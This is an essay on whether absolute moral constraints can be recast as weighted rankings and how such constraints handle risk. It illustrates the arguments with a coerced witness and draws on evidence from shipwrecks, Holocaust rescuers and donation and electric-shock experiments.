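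Rankings that differ between people may still not be enough. Suppose the witness knows that if he refuses today, he will weaken and testify falsely five times next month. If he ranks outcomes by how many times he lies, he should lie now. A strict constraint forbids this, just as it seemed wrong for the bomber to kill a sixth person to save his five victims. To match the constraint, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the person, so that today's lie outweighs next month's five. Portmore would rather accept some of these trades. He thinks a person may break a promise to help a friend move house if doing so avoids breaking five comparable promises later.

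### Brown's three conditions

Brown uses a strict definition to show that some theories cannot be consequentialized. He treats a moral theory as a rule that picks out the permissible outcomes from any finite set an agent might have to choose from. The theory counts as consequentialist if the permissible outcomes are always the highest-ranked available ones on a single complete ranking that is the same for every choice and every agent. Brown proves that a theory has such a ranking exactly when it meets three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

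Agent neutrality means that two agents choosing from the same outcomes are permitted to choose the same ones. A constraint against false testimony violates it. Suppose that in one outcome only you testify falsely, and in another only I do. Each of us ought to choose the outcome in which the other testifies falsely, so we cannot both follow the same ranking of outcomes.

Portmore and Dreier can reply that they never meant to use a single ranking. Brown considers this reply and objects that there would then be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. A master ranking that compares outcomes for you with outcomes for me might restore one. But such comparisons make no difference to what either of us should do, so many different master rankings would fit the same theory equally well. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, thinks that whether such views are really consequentialist is mainly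 a question of terminology. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argues that the contrast between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

Moral dilemmas are harder to dismiss as a matter of words. Hard constraints left the promise-bound witness with no permissible option, and no complete ranking of his options can produce that result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that something better is always available. Brown does not accept circular rankings as rankings of what is better. In any case, they could not represent the witness's dilemma, because he has only two options and each would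 have to be better than the other.

Dominance requires that if one outcome is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one can never become right while the right one is still available. Brown illustrates a violation with a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best. If the options have totals of 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is not. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the option worth 80 becomes permissible even though the one worth 100 is still available.

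Permission to sacrifice oneself can have the same effect. On a view proposed by Ted Sider, an act is right if it is best for everyone, or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose Anna can give herself and a stranger one unit of well-being each, give one unit to the stranger alone, or keep one unit for herself. She may benefit them both, or only the stranger, but not only herself. If she can no longer benefit them both, benefiting only herself becomes permissible too. Brown notes that one of Portmore's theories, which likewise combines two standards, also violates dominance.

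A hard constraint on one person's conduct at one time can be rewritten as a ranking of his acts, unless it can leave him with no permissible act. The ranking places every permitted act above every forbidden one and uses survival to order the acts within each group. The original witness could therefore be following either the constraint or this ranking, and nobody could tell which from what he did.

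### Describing the options differently

A consequentializer can get round the dominance condition by describing the options in more detail. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) illustrates the problem with an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest will not take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, he may take the medium one, but if the big piece has gone, he must not take the medium one. No ranking of the three pieces can represent this rule, because the small piece would have to both rank above the medium piece and not rank above it.

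A ranking can represent any rule if every option belongs to only one situation, so that a medium piece beside a big one counts as a different option from a medium piece beside a small one. It could even represent a rule that permits the witness to lie on Tuesdays and forbids it on Wednesdays. Dietrich and List conclude that consequentializing has limits unless one allows redescriptions that explain nothing.

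They propose to represent a moral theory by stating which properties of the options matter in each situation, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. The polite guest's rule is then easy to state, because the relevant property is whether a piece is the biggest on offer. For the witness with a hard constraint, the relevant property is whether an option involves false testimony, and this outweighs any amount of survival. Their method covers theories that no ranking can represent, and it records a theory's reasons as well as its verdicts.

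However, choices alone may not settle which properties those are. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, one could predict the same choice from the colour of the cups, though the colour is not the drinker's reason. Similarly, if every false statement the ruler wants happens to be in writing, the witness's choices also fit a refusal to sign anything. To find out his reasons, one would have to offer him a true statement to sign, or ask him.

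Some philosophers use a ranking without believing that it gives anyone's reasons for acting. Lazar consequentializes his own theory only to apply decision theory to cases where people don't know all the facts. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily. So they think non-consequentialists can use decision theory too, but that it isn't necessarily neutral between ethical theories.

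The philosopher David Lewis held both that rational people maximise expected value and that consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan finds this combination strange but not inconsistent. Someone both rational and moral would maximise something other than moral value. For the witness, such a score might simply summarise what he is prepared to do.

### Same choices, same theory?

Dreier goes further than Lazar, arguing in later work that if a constraint and a ranking give the same verdicts in every possible case, they are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He holds that our idea of a good outcome is not definite enough to be separate from our idea of what we should choose. If so, "he must not lie" and "the outcome in which he lies ranks lower" differ only in wording.

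Even if Dreier is right, it doesn't follow that constraints are really weights, because weights can also be rewritten as constraints. If the two forms are equivalent, neither is more fundamental. A witness with *w* = 1 will commit a wrong of 60 only if refusing would lower his chance of living by more than 60 points. One could equally say that he has an absolute constraint against false testimony that gains him 60 points or less. Followers of Kant can likewise restate utilitarianism in their own terms, by holding that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure.

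The ease of these translations makes some philosophers suspicious. Nozick called it a gimmick to restate side constraints as goals. Brown replies that consequentialism still has content even if "the good" means whatever ought to be maximised. Chemists who used "phlogiston" to mean whatever burning things give off were still wrong, because nothing fits that description. Consequentialism would be wrong in the same way if no single ranking fitted the true morality. Brown's defence works because his definition is strict, so it isn't available to someone who lets the ranking vary with the person, the time and the options.

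Dietrich and List compare the dispute to one about science. Two theories may predict all the same observations but disagree about what causes them. People who think science is only for predicting observations will see little at stake, while people who want to know what the world is like will think at most one of the theories is true. Likewise, someone who only wants to know whether the witness may testify can use either formula, but someone who asks why he may not testify will want to know whether the reason is what he would be doing to the accused or how the outcomes rank.

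Portmore is a consequentializer, but he agrees with Dreier's critics on this point. He writes that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right". In a later version of his argument, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, he considers someone who gives the aim of not committing murder lexical priority over every other aim. Neither that person nor someone who accepts a side constraint against murder would ever think murder permissible. Portmore still counts these as different views, because they give different accounts of why murder is wrong.

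Theories that agree in their verdicts can also start to disagree when someone changes his mind about something else. Suppose one person thinks that acts are right if they maximise happiness, and another thinks that they are right if God wills them, and that God wills us to maximise happiness. They agree about every act. But if both became convinced that God wills cruelty, only the second would have to conclude that cruelty is right. A change of belief could not make a Celsius reading conflict with its Fahrenheit equivalent in this way, because a fixed formula converts one into the other.

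### Portmore's defence

If the theories differ, a consequentializer has to show that the ranking gives the better explanation. Portmore argues that it is simpler, because it relies on two claims that defenders of side constraints should already accept. The first is that people ought to have certain aims, such as saving lives and keeping promises. This would explain why someone who breaks a small promise to save a life should still regret it. The second is that people ought to pursue these aims when nothing else is at stake. Portmore thinks that these claims, with the right weights for each aim, are enough to explain when breaking a promise is wrong, without a separate limit on how people pursue their aims.

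W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought such explanations had the order reversed. Even if broken promises are bad, he argued, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. Similarly, the witness should prefer not to lie because lying would wrong the accused. Portmore answers that people who act intentionally always aim at something, so reasons to act must come from reasons to want what the act would achieve.

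Christopher Howard, like Emet in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, objects that rewriting a constraint as a weight gives the wrong reason for refusing to violate it. In Howard's example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The obvious reason not to kill him is that he is a person and not a tool for saving others. Howard thinks a consequentializer must instead appeal to your preference for not killing anyone yourself, which is self-indulgent when five people are about to die.

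Portmore replies that the preference can come from respect for the victim. The witness owes the accused respect, so he ought to prefer not to use him, and lying is wrong because it would lead to an outcome he ought not to prefer. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, because the reason still ultimately comes from the accused. But if respect for the accused explains why the witness should not want to use him, it seems able to explain directly why he must not use him, which would make the preference an unnecessary step.

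Portmore needs that step because he thinks all reasons for acting depend on aims. He also allows that an aim may be simply to perform the act, as when someone runs just to run. The witness's only aim may then be to refuse, which a defender of side constraints can accept. They still disagree about whether the witness should refuse because he ought to want to, or the other way round.

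## Constraints and weights under risk

So far the witness has known which of his acts would be wrong, even when he did not know whether he would survive them. Suppose instead that the ruler hands him a stack of sealed statements and orders him to sign one unread or be executed. Some of the statements falsely accuse innocent men, and the rest are harmless. The weighted model handles this easily by multiplying the wrong by its probability. A hard constraint against false accusations is more difficult to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about killing. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, it is unclear how to judge an act with a minuscule risk of killing one.

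### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory rests on a few assumptions about preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. One of them, the continuity axiom, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The odds in that gamble give the value of B relative to A and C.

A witness who would rather die than make a false accusation prefers living innocently to dying innocently, and dying innocently to living after a false accusation. By the axiom, there must be some share of false statements in the stack, *q*, at which signing is exactly as good as dying. As before, let certain survival be worth 100, death 0, and let a false accusation be a wrong of 60. Signing is then worth 100 − 60*wq*, which equals 0 when

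*w* = 5/(3*q*).

If he is indifferent when five statements in six are false, his *w* is 2. If he is indifferent when one in a hundred is false, it is about 167. For any *q* above zero, his weight is finite and he has an exchange rate. The weight may also commit him to more than he expected. A witness with *w* = 2 would die before making an accusation he knew to be false, yet he would sign a statement drawn from a stack in which 80% were false, because signing would still have a net value of 100 − 96 = 4.

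Anyone who gives ethics lexical priority must deny the continuity axiom. A witness with this priority would rather die than sign a statement drawn from a stack that contained one false statement among a billion harmless ones. Defenders of continuity doubt that anybody lives like this. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whom Smith quotes, observe that many people say they would accept no gamble, at any odds, between losing their life and winning $10. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Anyone who denies continuity must either refuse to cross the street for the $10 or explain how crossing differs from accepting the gamble.

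An agent who gives up continuity but keeps the other axioms can still rank every pair of options, unlike someone with incomplete preferences. Representing this ranking requires a list of numbers for each option instead of a single score.

### Infinite weights

Making the weight infinite would keep the single score and ensure that no amount of survival could make up for a wrong, but it would also make every risk of that wrong equally bad, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. This is why Smith's three drugs came out equally bad, although the first, with a 0.2 chance of killing the patient, was 20 million times as likely to do so as the last. Two deaths would also be no worse than one, unless the modeller introduced infinities of different sizes.

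Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, points out that when every option might break an absolute rule, expected value theory permits all of them, because they tie for the highest score. In his example, an official could choose either of two speed limits for self-driving cars, however much more dangerous one was, as long as both might lead to a pedestrian's death. This is the opposite of the paralysis that critics of absolute rules sometimes describe, in which every option is forbidden.

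Placing an infinite value on survival fails in the same way. If the witness's life is worth infinity, a 10% or 30% chance of living is also worth infinity. He would have no reason to prefer fleeing the night before to staying and refusing, or to prefer certain survival to either. The wrong of testifying falsely would not lower its score, because infinity minus 60*w* is still infinity. If he gave infinite weight to both his life and the wrong, false testimony would score infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

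### Any risk, certain violation or a threshold

The difficulty also arises without infinite numbers. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, 2006) raised it with the case of a skier who is endangering other people's lives, possibly on purpose. If killing him would be absolutely wrong unless he is doing it on purpose, how sure must you be that he is before you shoot? *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the problem to every theory that gives one consideration lexical priority over another, and criticizes three possible answers.

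One way to apply a constraint under risk is to forbid any act that has any chance of breaking it. That would rule out almost everything, since anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten.

Another option is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the constraint, but then it would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain. If the constraint is against sending an innocent man to his death, the witness can always say that the judge might not believe him, or that the accused might be guilty.

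The remaining answer is to set a threshold for probability, rather than for the level of loss as in a threshold constraint. Suppose the witness may sign if the chance of a false accusation is below 5% and enough is at stake, but may never sign if the chance is higher. The ruler demands his signature on Monday and again on Tuesday, each time on a statement drawn from a stack in which 4% are false. Each signature is permissible on its own. But if the two draws are independent, the chance that both statements are harmless is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so the chance of at least one false accusation is 7.84%. This is above the 5% limit, so he must not sign on both days, even though he may sign on each day whatever he does on the other.

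Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle, that two rights don't make a wrong. The words "whatever he does on the other" matter because one act can make another dangerous. A bomb-disposal officer may cut the red wire or the blue wire but not both, because cutting both would set off the bomb. The witness's choices aren't linked in this way, since signing on Monday doesn't make Tuesday's statement any more likely to be false.

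An absolutist can reply that the witness must add up his risks, so if he signs on Monday, he may not sign on Tuesday. Huemer answers with criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.005%, a thousandth of the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one mistake passes 5% after about 1,026 convictions, and the courts would have to stop. If each juror counts only her own verdicts, a juror who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence must be about 99% sure to convict again, while a new juror beside her needs to be only 95% sure.

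Another reply applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. The witness may then sign on both days if the statements concern different men, since neither man's risk is above 4%. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, he may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy the city.

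A defender of hard constraints might hope to avoid probabilities by forbidding only what the agent intends. This helps in the original case, where the witness knows he is lying even if he doesn't know whether his testimony will hang anyone. It doesn't help with the sealed statements, because he intends only to sign whichever one he draws. Huemer finds a similar problem in a rule against intentionally harming the innocent. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government could say that he never intended his victims to be innocent, and that killing soldiers would have served him just as well. To condemn him, the rule would have to forbid intentionally harming people who are probably innocent, which raises the question of how probable their innocence must be.

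Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight *W*, so that a probability *p* of a wrong counts for *p* × *W*. If a false accusation has a weight of 120, a 4% risk of one counts for 4.8 on Monday, 4.8 on Tuesday and 9.6 over both days. The witness can then treat the days separately or together without contradicting himself. He can still care a great deal about false accusations, but he no longer has a hard constraint against them.

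### Lexicographic averages and negligible risks

Lee-Stronach argues that absolutists don't have to go that far. He gives each outcome a list of numbers, as in lexical priority, and averages each position in the list separately before comparing the options. In the first position, the doctor's three drugs average −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, while leaving the patient untreated scores −1, so the doctor must give the third drug.

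This fixes the problem with infinite penalties, but very small risks can still determine the choice. Smith imagines a friend with a headache and a short drive to a pharmacy, where the drive has a 0.00000001 chance of killing someone. The drive has an expected score of (−0.00000001, 0), and leaving the friend in pain scores (0, −1). Staying at home scores higher on the first number, so the headache has no effect on the choice. Since two acts hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of wrongdoing, the second number, which measures the witness's survival, would rarely affect his decision.

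Lee-Stronach's solution is to leave out negligible risks. If any chance below one in 50 million is negligible, the drive scores (0, 0) and beats the headache. But whether a risk is negligible can depend on how one describes it. Smith shows this with a pile of pills, some of them poisoned, and the stack of statements has the same problem. Suppose that ten statements in a hundred are false and that any chance below 2% is negligible (far too high a threshold, but it keeps the arithmetic simple). The witness could list the outcomes of signing in several ways.

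| Outcomes of signing | Ignore chances below 2% | Ignore chances below 2% of the likeliest outcome's |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement (10%) or a harmless one (90%) | May not sign | May not sign |
| Ten different false statements (1% each) or a harmless one (90%) | May sign | May sign |
| A hundred different statements (1% each) | No answer | May not sign |

In the bottom row, the witness has nothing to average because under the simple rule he must ignore every possible outcome. The right-hand column uses Lee-Stronach's own remedy, which compares each outcome with the most likely one. This always gives the witness an answer, but the answer still changes with the description.

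Agreeing on a standard description would not always help. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles and have an absolute duty not to kill civilians. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If that happened, Boris's would hit a building with 100 people inside, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit either of two buildings, one containing 99 people and the other 101. If chances below 0.3% are negligible, Boris has to count his 0.4% risk, but Doris can ignore both of her 0.2% risks. So she may test her missile and he may not, although they put the same number of people at risk on average.

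Someone who ignores small risks has no reason to make them smaller. Barrington describes a man choosing between a safe car and a self-driving car that is even less likely to kill anyone and otherwise just as good. If both risks are negligible, he has no reason to choose the safer car.

### Risk as abnormality

Smith's own proposal, published in July 2025, keeps the lexicographic averages but changes which risks count as negligible. He measures risk by abnormality as well as by probability. The more explanation an outcome would need if it happened, the more abnormal it is. If a sober driver in a sound car killed someone on a short trip, there would have to be some explanation, such as a blackout or tampered brakes. If the witness drew a false statement at random, nobody would need to explain why he drew that one, because he had to draw something.

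When one divides an outcome into parts, one also divides its probability, which is why the witness could make the danger seem to disappear. Abnormality doesn't divide in this way. Smith gives the example of someone who spends an hour in a quarantine facility without protection and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of infection in any particular second is only about 0.02%, but infection in that second would be no more abnormal than infection at some point in the hour. In his system, normal outcomes have an abnormality of 0, and

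abnormality of (A or B) = the lower of the abnormalities of A and B.

The witness ignores outcomes whose abnormality is above a set level, adjusts the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compares the lexicographic averages. However finely he divides an outcome, at least one part is as normal as the whole, so he can never end up ignoring everything.

This gives Smith an answer to the argument about the dropped $10 bill. One may cross the street but refuse a gamble with the same odds, because a fatal accident while crossing would be abnormal and losing the gamble would not. But this makes the constraint extremely strict about gambles. The witness must die rather than sign a statement drawn from a stack in which one in a billion is false, though he may drive to the pharmacy at ten times the risk of killing someone. It is hard to see why the people at risk should worry less about the drive.

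Smith points out another problem: an outcome can be probable and still abnormal, so people might be entitled to ignore a likely danger. He suggests a stricter standard when the stakes are high, and adds that his rule permits people to ignore such risks but doesn't require them to. He admits that the problem remains troubling. The same permission would let the man in Barrington's example take the more dangerous car. Describing outcomes in more detail can also change the verdict, although Smith shows that the verdict eventually stops changing.

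### Bounded values

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism within orthodox expected utility theory, so they can keep continuity. According to Barrington, their model caps the total value of lesser goods. Each further benefit counts for less than the one before, so the total approaches the cap but never reaches it.

Suppose a false accusation counts as −20,000, while everything the witness could gain by signing, for himself and his family, adds up to less than 1,000. No gain could then justify an accusation he knew to be false, or one with a 5% or greater chance of being false, because 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. But a smaller risk can be worth taking. If his own life is worth 600, saving it exactly balances a 3% chance of a false accusation. The probability threshold therefore follows from the weights and doesn't have to be added separately.

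It also deals with the signatures on Monday and Tuesday. Each has an expected cost of 4% of 20,000, or 800. If the witness gains 900 by signing on Monday, that signature is worthwhile. But he could then gain less than 100 by signing on Tuesday, which doesn't justify another 800. Whether he may sign on Tuesday depends on what he did on Monday, so Huemer's principle doesn't apply.

The drawback is that equal benefits no longer have equal value. Smith objects that if the first headache counts for 1, the next for a half and the next for a quarter, some people's well-being matters less than other people's. Barrington gives a more extreme example. Suppose that saving one life is worth 1 million points, saving any number of lives is worth less than 5 million, and a dollar is worth 1. A charity director is about to save 5 million people, and he can either save one more person or keep a dollar. The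 first life accounts for 1 million points, so the other 4,999,999 are worth less than 4 million in total, or less than about 0.8 each on average. Each life adds less than the one before, so one more is worth less than a dollar, and on this view he should keep the dollar.

People who believe in hard constraints may make the more basic objection that the witness still trades ethics off against survival, since his life is worth exactly as much as avoiding a 3% chance of a false accusation.

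### Filtering before maximising

Under Barrington's own proposal, filtered maximisation, the agent first scores each act for duty alone, averaging over the possible outcomes, and rejects any act that scores below a set limit. The best remaining act is the one with the highest overall expected value, which includes both the risk to duty and everything else.

Suppose a false accusation scores −1,000 for duty and the limit is −50. Signing a statement from a stack in which 4% are false scores −40 on average and passes. If 8% are false, it scores −80 and fails, whatever the witness could gain by signing. Because the filter uses averages, it doesn't matter how finely he describes the outcomes. Boris and Doris each risk 0.4 deaths on average, so the rule treats them alike. Small risks still count in the second step, so a driver should prefer the safer of two otherwise identical cars.

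The filter still violates Huemer's principle, because the signatures on Monday and Tuesday score −40 each and pass separately, but together score −80 and fail. Barrington also leaves open what an agent should do if every option fails, as might happen to the witness who had promised to lie.

Barrington acknowledges that filtered maximisation violates some standard principles of decision theory, including independence. Under independence, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when a coin toss decides whether you get the option you chose or some third thing. Suppose the witness's life is worth 100 and 8% of the statements are false. Signing is worth 100 − 80 = 20 overall and dying is worth 0, but the filter rules out signing. Now suppose the ruler will toss a coin, and the witness goes free on tails but must sign from the same stack or die on heads. Before the toss,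 a plan to sign on heads has a duty score of only −40, so it passes the filter, and it is better overall than a plan to refuse. But if the coin lands on heads, the duty score for signing is −80 again, and the filter forbids him to carry out his plan.

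## How people have chosen between their lives and moral rules

Kant imagined a man who would not say in advance whether he would refuse to lie on pain of death. Researchers cannot put anyone in that position. The closest evidence comes from shipwrecks and from people who hid Jews from the Nazis. Lives were at stake in both, but it is hard to tell why people acted as they did. Experiments can separate people's reasons more clearly, but the volunteers risk only a little money or a few electric shocks.

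### The Titanic and the Lusitania

The Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912 and took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink. The Lusitania sank in 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in May 1915. Both captains ordered women and children into the lifeboats first, and roughly a third of the people on each ship survived.

Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010) compared the survivors of the Titanic and the Lusitania in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, children, people with children and women aged 16 to 35 had the best chances of surviving on the Titanic. On the Lusitania, men and women aged 16 to 35 did best, as one would expect if the fittest passengers got to the boats first. First-class passengers fared best on the Titanic and worst on the Lusitania.

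Torgler told Science News that "the key is time". On this account, sudden danger sets off an instinct to save oneself, and social norms take longer to affect what people do. If that is right, a passenger's weight *w* is not fixed. It would be close to zero in the first few minutes and rise as he had time to think.

Two ships are weak evidence for this because they also differed in other ways. The Lusitania listed so steeply that the crew struggled to launch the lifeboats. If only strong people could reach a boat, they would have survived at a higher rate even if every man aboard had been willing to wait. Frey and colleagues had also already reported much of the Titanic evidence in an earlier paper, and they apologised in a published correction for not citing it.

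Even on a single ship, it is hard to measure how far people followed the rule. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* points out that more than two thirds of the people on the Titanic died, so requiring every woman and child to have survived would be too strict a test of whether the crew followed it. Simply counting survivors doesn't work either, because most of the people aboard were men.

### Eighteen shipwrecks

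In *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, Elinder and Erixson (2012) added 16 ships. Their 18 disasters run from 1852 to 2011 and involve more than 15,000 people. Each ship carried at least 100 people, of whom at least 5% survived and at least 5% died. Women had a clear survival advantage over men on only two ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead (a British troopship that sank in 1852), and a clear disadvantage on 11. On the 16 ships that nobody had analysed this way before, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, although their duty was to get the passengers off.

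Elinder and Erixson's results count against Torgler's explanation. Women's chances of survival, relative to men's, were no better when the ship sank slowly. Elinder and Erixson classed each sinking as quick or slow after adjusting for the number of people aboard, with 30 minutes as the dividing line for a ship of average size.

The captain's orders may have mattered more. When the captain ordered "women and children first", women's survival rate relative to men's was 9.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for other differences between the ships. This estimate is fragile, because only three of the 16 captains gave the order, and the effect nearly disappears in a simpler analysis.

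A man who obeys such an order may not be acting for moral reasons. Officers on the Titanic reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Suppose a passenger has a 60% chance of living if he pushes ahead and a 20% chance if he waits, and that pushing ahead is a wrong of 20 units. He waits only if *w* is at least 2. If an armed officer cuts his chance from pushing ahead to 30%, he waits if *w* is at least 0.5. An observer who saw him wait but ignored the gun would conclude that *w* was at least 2, which is four times the true minimum.

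Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in disasters at sea. This goes further than their data allow. Men are on average stronger, which helps when climbing the stairs of a tilting ship, so they would survive at a higher rate even if nobody pushed. Elinder and Erixson therefore regard a small disadvantage for women as ambiguous, but argue that one as large as they found means that men rarely gave way. They also found that people travelling in groups were less likely to survive than those travelling alone. Perhaps groups move more slowly, but some of those passengers may have died because they stayed to help family or friends.

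People do help one another in other emergencies. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* describes a crush at a concert by The Who, in which men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men, and a nightclub fire in which people gave more help to the elderly and infirm. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a study of an evacuation drill, calls the usual picture of panic and selfishness a myth that persists partly because researchers cannot plan or repeat a disaster.

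On balance, the shipwrecks fit a weighted model better than a hard constraint, since most people seem to have kept the rule only when it was safe or when someone enforced it. But a man who takes a lifeboat seat is usually failing to make a sacrifice, which is different from sending someone to the gallows. Many people who believe in a hard constraint against killing would allow him to take the seat, so his behaviour is weak evidence of how he would act in the witness's place.

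### Rescuers who said they had no choice

The American political scientist Kristen Renwick Monroe interviewed people who had sheltered Jews or helped them escape in Nazi-occupied Europe, often at the risk of their own lives and their families'. *The Hand of Compassion* (2004) presents five of them at length. When Monroe asked why they had done it, they tended to be puzzled. They said they had had no choice, or asked what else they could have done. Monroe concluded that they saw themselves as bound to all other human beings, and so did not consider turning someone away as an option.

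An earlier and much larger study had similar results. Samuel and Pearl Oliner's *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) compared 406 rescuers with 126 people who lived in the same countries but rescued no one. More than 70% of the rescuers said they had decided to help within minutes, and 80% said they had consulted nobody. If they remembered correctly, people don't always need time to put a moral rule before their own safety.

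These accounts sound like Williams's practical necessity, or like McDowell's idea that a virtuous person sees no reason to do what virtue forbids. They don't sound like weighing. The rescuers did weigh the danger when they decided how to help, since they forged papers, built hiding places and lied to the police. This is how someone with a hard constraint would behave, ruling out betrayal and then looking for the safest permitted option. (It was not Kant's constraint, because he held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding.)

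However, Monroe's rescuers were recalling decisions from forty or fifty years earlier. By then they knew that they had survived, and many had received honours for what they did. A person who agonised for a week in 1942 might honestly remember having no doubts. Saying "I had no choice" is also a modest way to deflect praise. The people they saved could often confirm what the rescuers had done, but not what they had been thinking.

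The samples also exclude rescuers whom the Germans caught and killed, and people who helped for a while and then gave up out of fear are less likely to come forward. The Oliners' comparison group helps answer some questions, such as how rescuers' upbringing differed from other people's, but it doesn't show what a rescuer would have done if the danger had been greater.

Someone with a very high *w* would also decide in minutes and feel that there was nothing to think about, just as most people don't deliberate about whether to steal a stranger's coat. The interviews are good evidence that some people risk death without consciously calculating. But they don't establish whether these people would have acted differently if the sacrifice had been greater, and one would need to know that to choose between the models.

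### A decision that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, tested for moral motives without asking people for their reasons. They let people decide how much money to give to charity and varied the probability that the decision would take effect.

Write *d* for the amount a person chooses to give and π for the probability that the gift goes through. Otherwise the charity receives a fixed sum, whatever the person chose. Someone who cares only about outcomes, including what happens to the charity, maximises

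π*u*(*d*) + (1 − π)*u*(fixed sum).

Only the first term depends on *d*. Lowering π shrinks that term in the same proportion for every possible gift, so the best gift stays the best. Someone who gives duty lexical priority over outcomes will also give the same amount, since duty does not depend on π. But suppose a person also attaches some moral value *b*(*d*) to choosing generously, whether or not the choice takes effect. That value does not depend on π, while the expected cost of generosity falls as π falls, so this person will usually give more when the gift is less likely to go through.

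Suppose the witness must write out his testimony, and the ruler will read it with probability π or else burn it unread and decide everyone's fate in some other way. If the ruler reads it, a false statement raises the witness's chance of living from 10% to 100%. Let *w* be 1, so the wrong counts for 60. A witness whose only moral concern is what happens to the accused expects to gain π × (90 − 60), or 30π, by lying. This is positive however small π is, so he always lies. A witness who objects to writing the lie itself expects to gain 90π − 60, so he lies only if π is greater than two thirds. A witness with a hard constraint never lies.

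Chen and Schonger ran their first experiment in Zurich with 264 people, most of whom had 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. Each person sealed a decision in an envelope, knowing whether the chance that the experimenters would open it was 15 in 16 or 3 in 16. A wheel then determined whether they opened the envelope or shredded it. In the 71 envelopes they opened, people gave an average of 25% when the decision was likely to count and 38% when it was not. The difference is large, but the sample is small, and in the main analysis the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

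In a second experiment, 902 people online each divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. They gave an average of 18% when their decision was certain to take effect and 27% when it had a 1% chance of taking effect. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the experimenters could see every decision, so some people may have wanted to impress them.

Perhaps people were instead trying to ensure that the charity got a certain amount on average. To test this, the experimenters set the fixed sum sometimes to nothing and sometimes to everything. A person with such a target should give more at low odds if the charity would otherwise get nothing, and less if it would otherwise get everything. People gave more in both cases. They also didn't spend less time on decisions that were unlikely to count, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the difference.

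The result favours a weighted model in which part of the weight attaches to the act itself, much as Levitt and List's moral term can. It does not show how many people have such motives, because each person saw only one probability. Some may have had a strict duty and others none, and neither group's choices would have varied with the probability, while the rest moved the average. Shredding also can't rule out that people chose generously to think well of themselves, since they still knew what they had chosen and the choice would probably cost them nothing. Chen and Schonger distinguish this motive from duty, but a change in donations could come from either.

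### Putting a price on pain

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) directly measured the rate at which people trade money against electric shocks. They paired 80 volunteers with 80 strangers. One person in each pair, the decider, repeatedly chose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. Sometimes the decider would receive the shocks and sometimes the stranger would, but the decider always got the money.

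*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains that the best model of these choices had one measure of harm aversion for oneself and another for the stranger. Each measure, written κ, runs from 0 to 1. (It is unrelated to Alger and Weibull's κ.) The decider accepts the extra shocks when

(1 − κ) × extra money > κ × extra shocks.

The price of a shock is therefore κ/(1 − κ). If κ is 0.25 for one's own pain and 0.4 for a stranger's, the price is about 33p for a shock to oneself and 67p for a shock to the stranger. These values are only illustrative, but Crockett's team did find that people, on average, gave up about twice as much money to spare a stranger as to spare themselves. At κ = 1 the price is infinite, so the model can represent someone who would refuse any amount of money for another shock to a stranger, although the average person's price was finite.

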